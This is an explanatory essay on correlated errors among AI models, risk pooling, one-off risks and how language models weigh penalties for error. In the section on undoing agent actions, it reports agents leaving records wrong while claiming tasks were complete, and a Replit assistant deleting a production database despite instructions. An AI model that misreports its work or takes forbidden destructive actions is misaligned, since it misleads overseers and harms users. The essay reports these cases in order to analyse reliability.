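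Copies of one AI model share their training and therefore many of their faults. Even different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, which makes 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

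Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Kelly and colleagues describe one group of spatial questions in which 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few failures.

Correlation between failures leaves their expected number unchanged. If each of 10,000 robots has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, about 100 fail. If a shared software fault instead has a 1% chance of stopping them all, the average is also 100. A repair shop that can handle 200 robots a day can keep up in the first case but not when the shared fault occurs. If failures do more harm when they coincide, correlation raises the expected loss, so even a risk-neutral company should pay to reduce the correlation.

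Waymo's self-driving taxis had this kind of problem during a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask for a confirmation check. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could depend on first moving another.

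Each request may have been reasonable for a single car, but the cars shared a limited supply of help, and the outage made them need it at the same time. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company planned to respond with a fleet-wide software update. Because the cars share software, one update can quickly correct them all, but an error in the update would also reach every car.

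### Sharing one result among many people

A group can also reduce each member's risk without repetition, by sharing a single gamble. In 1970, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued on this basis that a government should be nearly risk-neutral about public projects whose costs and benefits it spreads over many taxpayers.

Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining $200 million or losing $100 million. Dividing it among a million taxpayers gives each of them Samuelson's bet, while dividing it among 100 million gives each an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. The cautious person with exponential utility and a risk aversion of 0.005 per dollar refuses the first bet and accepts the second. The protection comes from subdividing the risk, so it works even for a project that nobody will repeat.

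For small stakes, a person would pay about half their risk aversion times the variance to avoid a risk. With 100 times as many taxpayers, the variance of each share is 10,000 times smaller, so together they would pay about 100 times less. If every taxpayer is as cautious as this person, the total falls from about $52 million, which is more than the expected gain of $50 million, to about $0.6 million.

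Arrow and Lind's argument holds only if the project's result is unrelated to the taxpayers' other income. If the project does badly in recessions, each share adds to a risk that people already bear. The cost of that extra risk to each taxpayer shrinks only in proportion to their share, so the total cost across all taxpayers does not disappear.

Sharing a risk also requires a loss that can be divided. If a software fault causes a company's car to injure a pedestrian, shareholders can split the financial cost, but the pedestrian still bears the whole injury. Similarly, if a reservoir fails and poisons a region's water, having more residents doesn't reduce the harm to each one. People who escaped the disaster may be able to compensate the victims with money, but if it strikes everyone, nobody is left to share the loss.

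### Simulated runs and real ones

A planner can crash any number of times in a simulator. *RAPTOR* (Patton, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) uses this freedom to choose cautious plans. It estimates the mean and variance of a plan's return from many simulated runs, then adjusts the actions to improve a weighted combination of the two. In one task, the vehicle's movements become erratic inside a square zone between the start and the goal. The risk-averse plan went around the zone and reached the goal, while the risk-neutral one did not.

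Simulated runs help the planner estimate the odds, but they do not average out the result of the real run. If 2% of 10,000 simulated landings fail, the estimate has a standard error of only 0.14 percentage points, yet the one real landing still has a 2% chance of failure. The simulated runs also share any error in the model. If the simulated atmosphere is too thick, it is too thick in all 10,000 landings, and running more will not correct the error.

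Planners of one-off space missions often work to a limit on the chance of failure. NASA's Europa Clipper, launched in 2024 to study one of Jupiter's moons, had to keep the chance of contaminating the moon's ocean below 1 in 10,000. A second mission could not undo that contamination, though it could replace a lost spacecraft.

Regulators set such limits for repeated activities too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would average one such error per century. Airlines can average over many flights, but passengers on a plane that crashes don't benefit from the flights that land safely.

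### Undoing an agent's actions

Whether a software agent gets a second try depends on whether someone can restore the system it changes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds, changing bookings and updating insurance claims. Each agent tried every task 20 times, and a program checked whether the records ended up correct.

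| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, but Li and colleagues restored the database before every attempt. A company therefore can't assume that repeated attempts would work as well in a live system, where a second attempt begins with whatever the first one left behind, which might include a refund to the wrong customer.

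Someone also has to notice the mistake. In about 10% of failed attempts, averaged across models, the agent changed a record and left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting that the task was complete. A backup can restore that record, but it can't recall an email or recover goods that the company has already shipped because of the error.

Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They argue that an average can hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately.

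Their separate safety score is still an average. It equals 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity, where each violation is rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent with a 1% chance of a severe violation gets 0.99, the same as one with a 4% chance of a minor violation. Severity is also capped at 1, so losing one customer's file and losing the whole database could count equally if a judge rated both as severe. A separate score makes safety harder to overlook, but it reflects the size of a disaster only if the severity scale does.

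### Language models and the penalty for error

Suppose an agent can either answer a question or decline it. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining earns nothing. If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p), so the agent should answer only if p is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 89% for a penalty of 8 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The agent becomes more cautious as the penalty rises, even though it is only maximising its expected score.

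*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested whether language models adjust in this way. It gave models multiple-choice questions they could decline, told them how many points each outcome was worth, and asked them to score as high as possible. On difficult science questions, three models declined 1% to 2% of the time when errors carried no penalty. When a correct answer earned nothing and an error lost a point, they should always have declined, but did so only 6% to 42% of the time. They also declined 3% to 6% of questions when even a random guess had a positive expected score.

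The models could follow the rule when the problem was a pure gamble. When the task was to open one of four boxes, only one of which held a prize, they declined at least 93% of the time if the expected score was negative. They calculated expected value in 95 of 100 sampled responses to these gambles, but in only 4 of 100 sampled responses to the science questions. In one response, the model declined to answer despite stating 95% confidence, because an error would lose 8 points, even though answering had an expected score of 0.55.

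Asking for the answer, the confidence and the decision in three separate steps usually helped. With a penalty of 8 points, the average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, still below the zero that a model would have scored by declining every question.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that newer models hardly adjusted when the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points. This fits the earlier results better than it appears to, because one of the three models in those results accounted for most of the change in how often they declined.

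Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can often estimate their uncertainty but do not use those estimates in their decisions. To test this, they made each model's decisions for it by applying the optimal threshold to its stated confidence. On a very hard set of questions, this improved the average score of all ten models under high penalties, but every score remained below zero, so poor confidence estimates were also part of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had an average gap of about 50 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy.

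Training can make models respond to penalties more sensibly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls leading models of the time "effectively penalty-blind", but reports that models trained with a penalty for wrong answers learned to adjust how often they abstained to the size of the penalty. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than a single model that had to adapt to different penalties. All of these experiments used models older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may respond differently.
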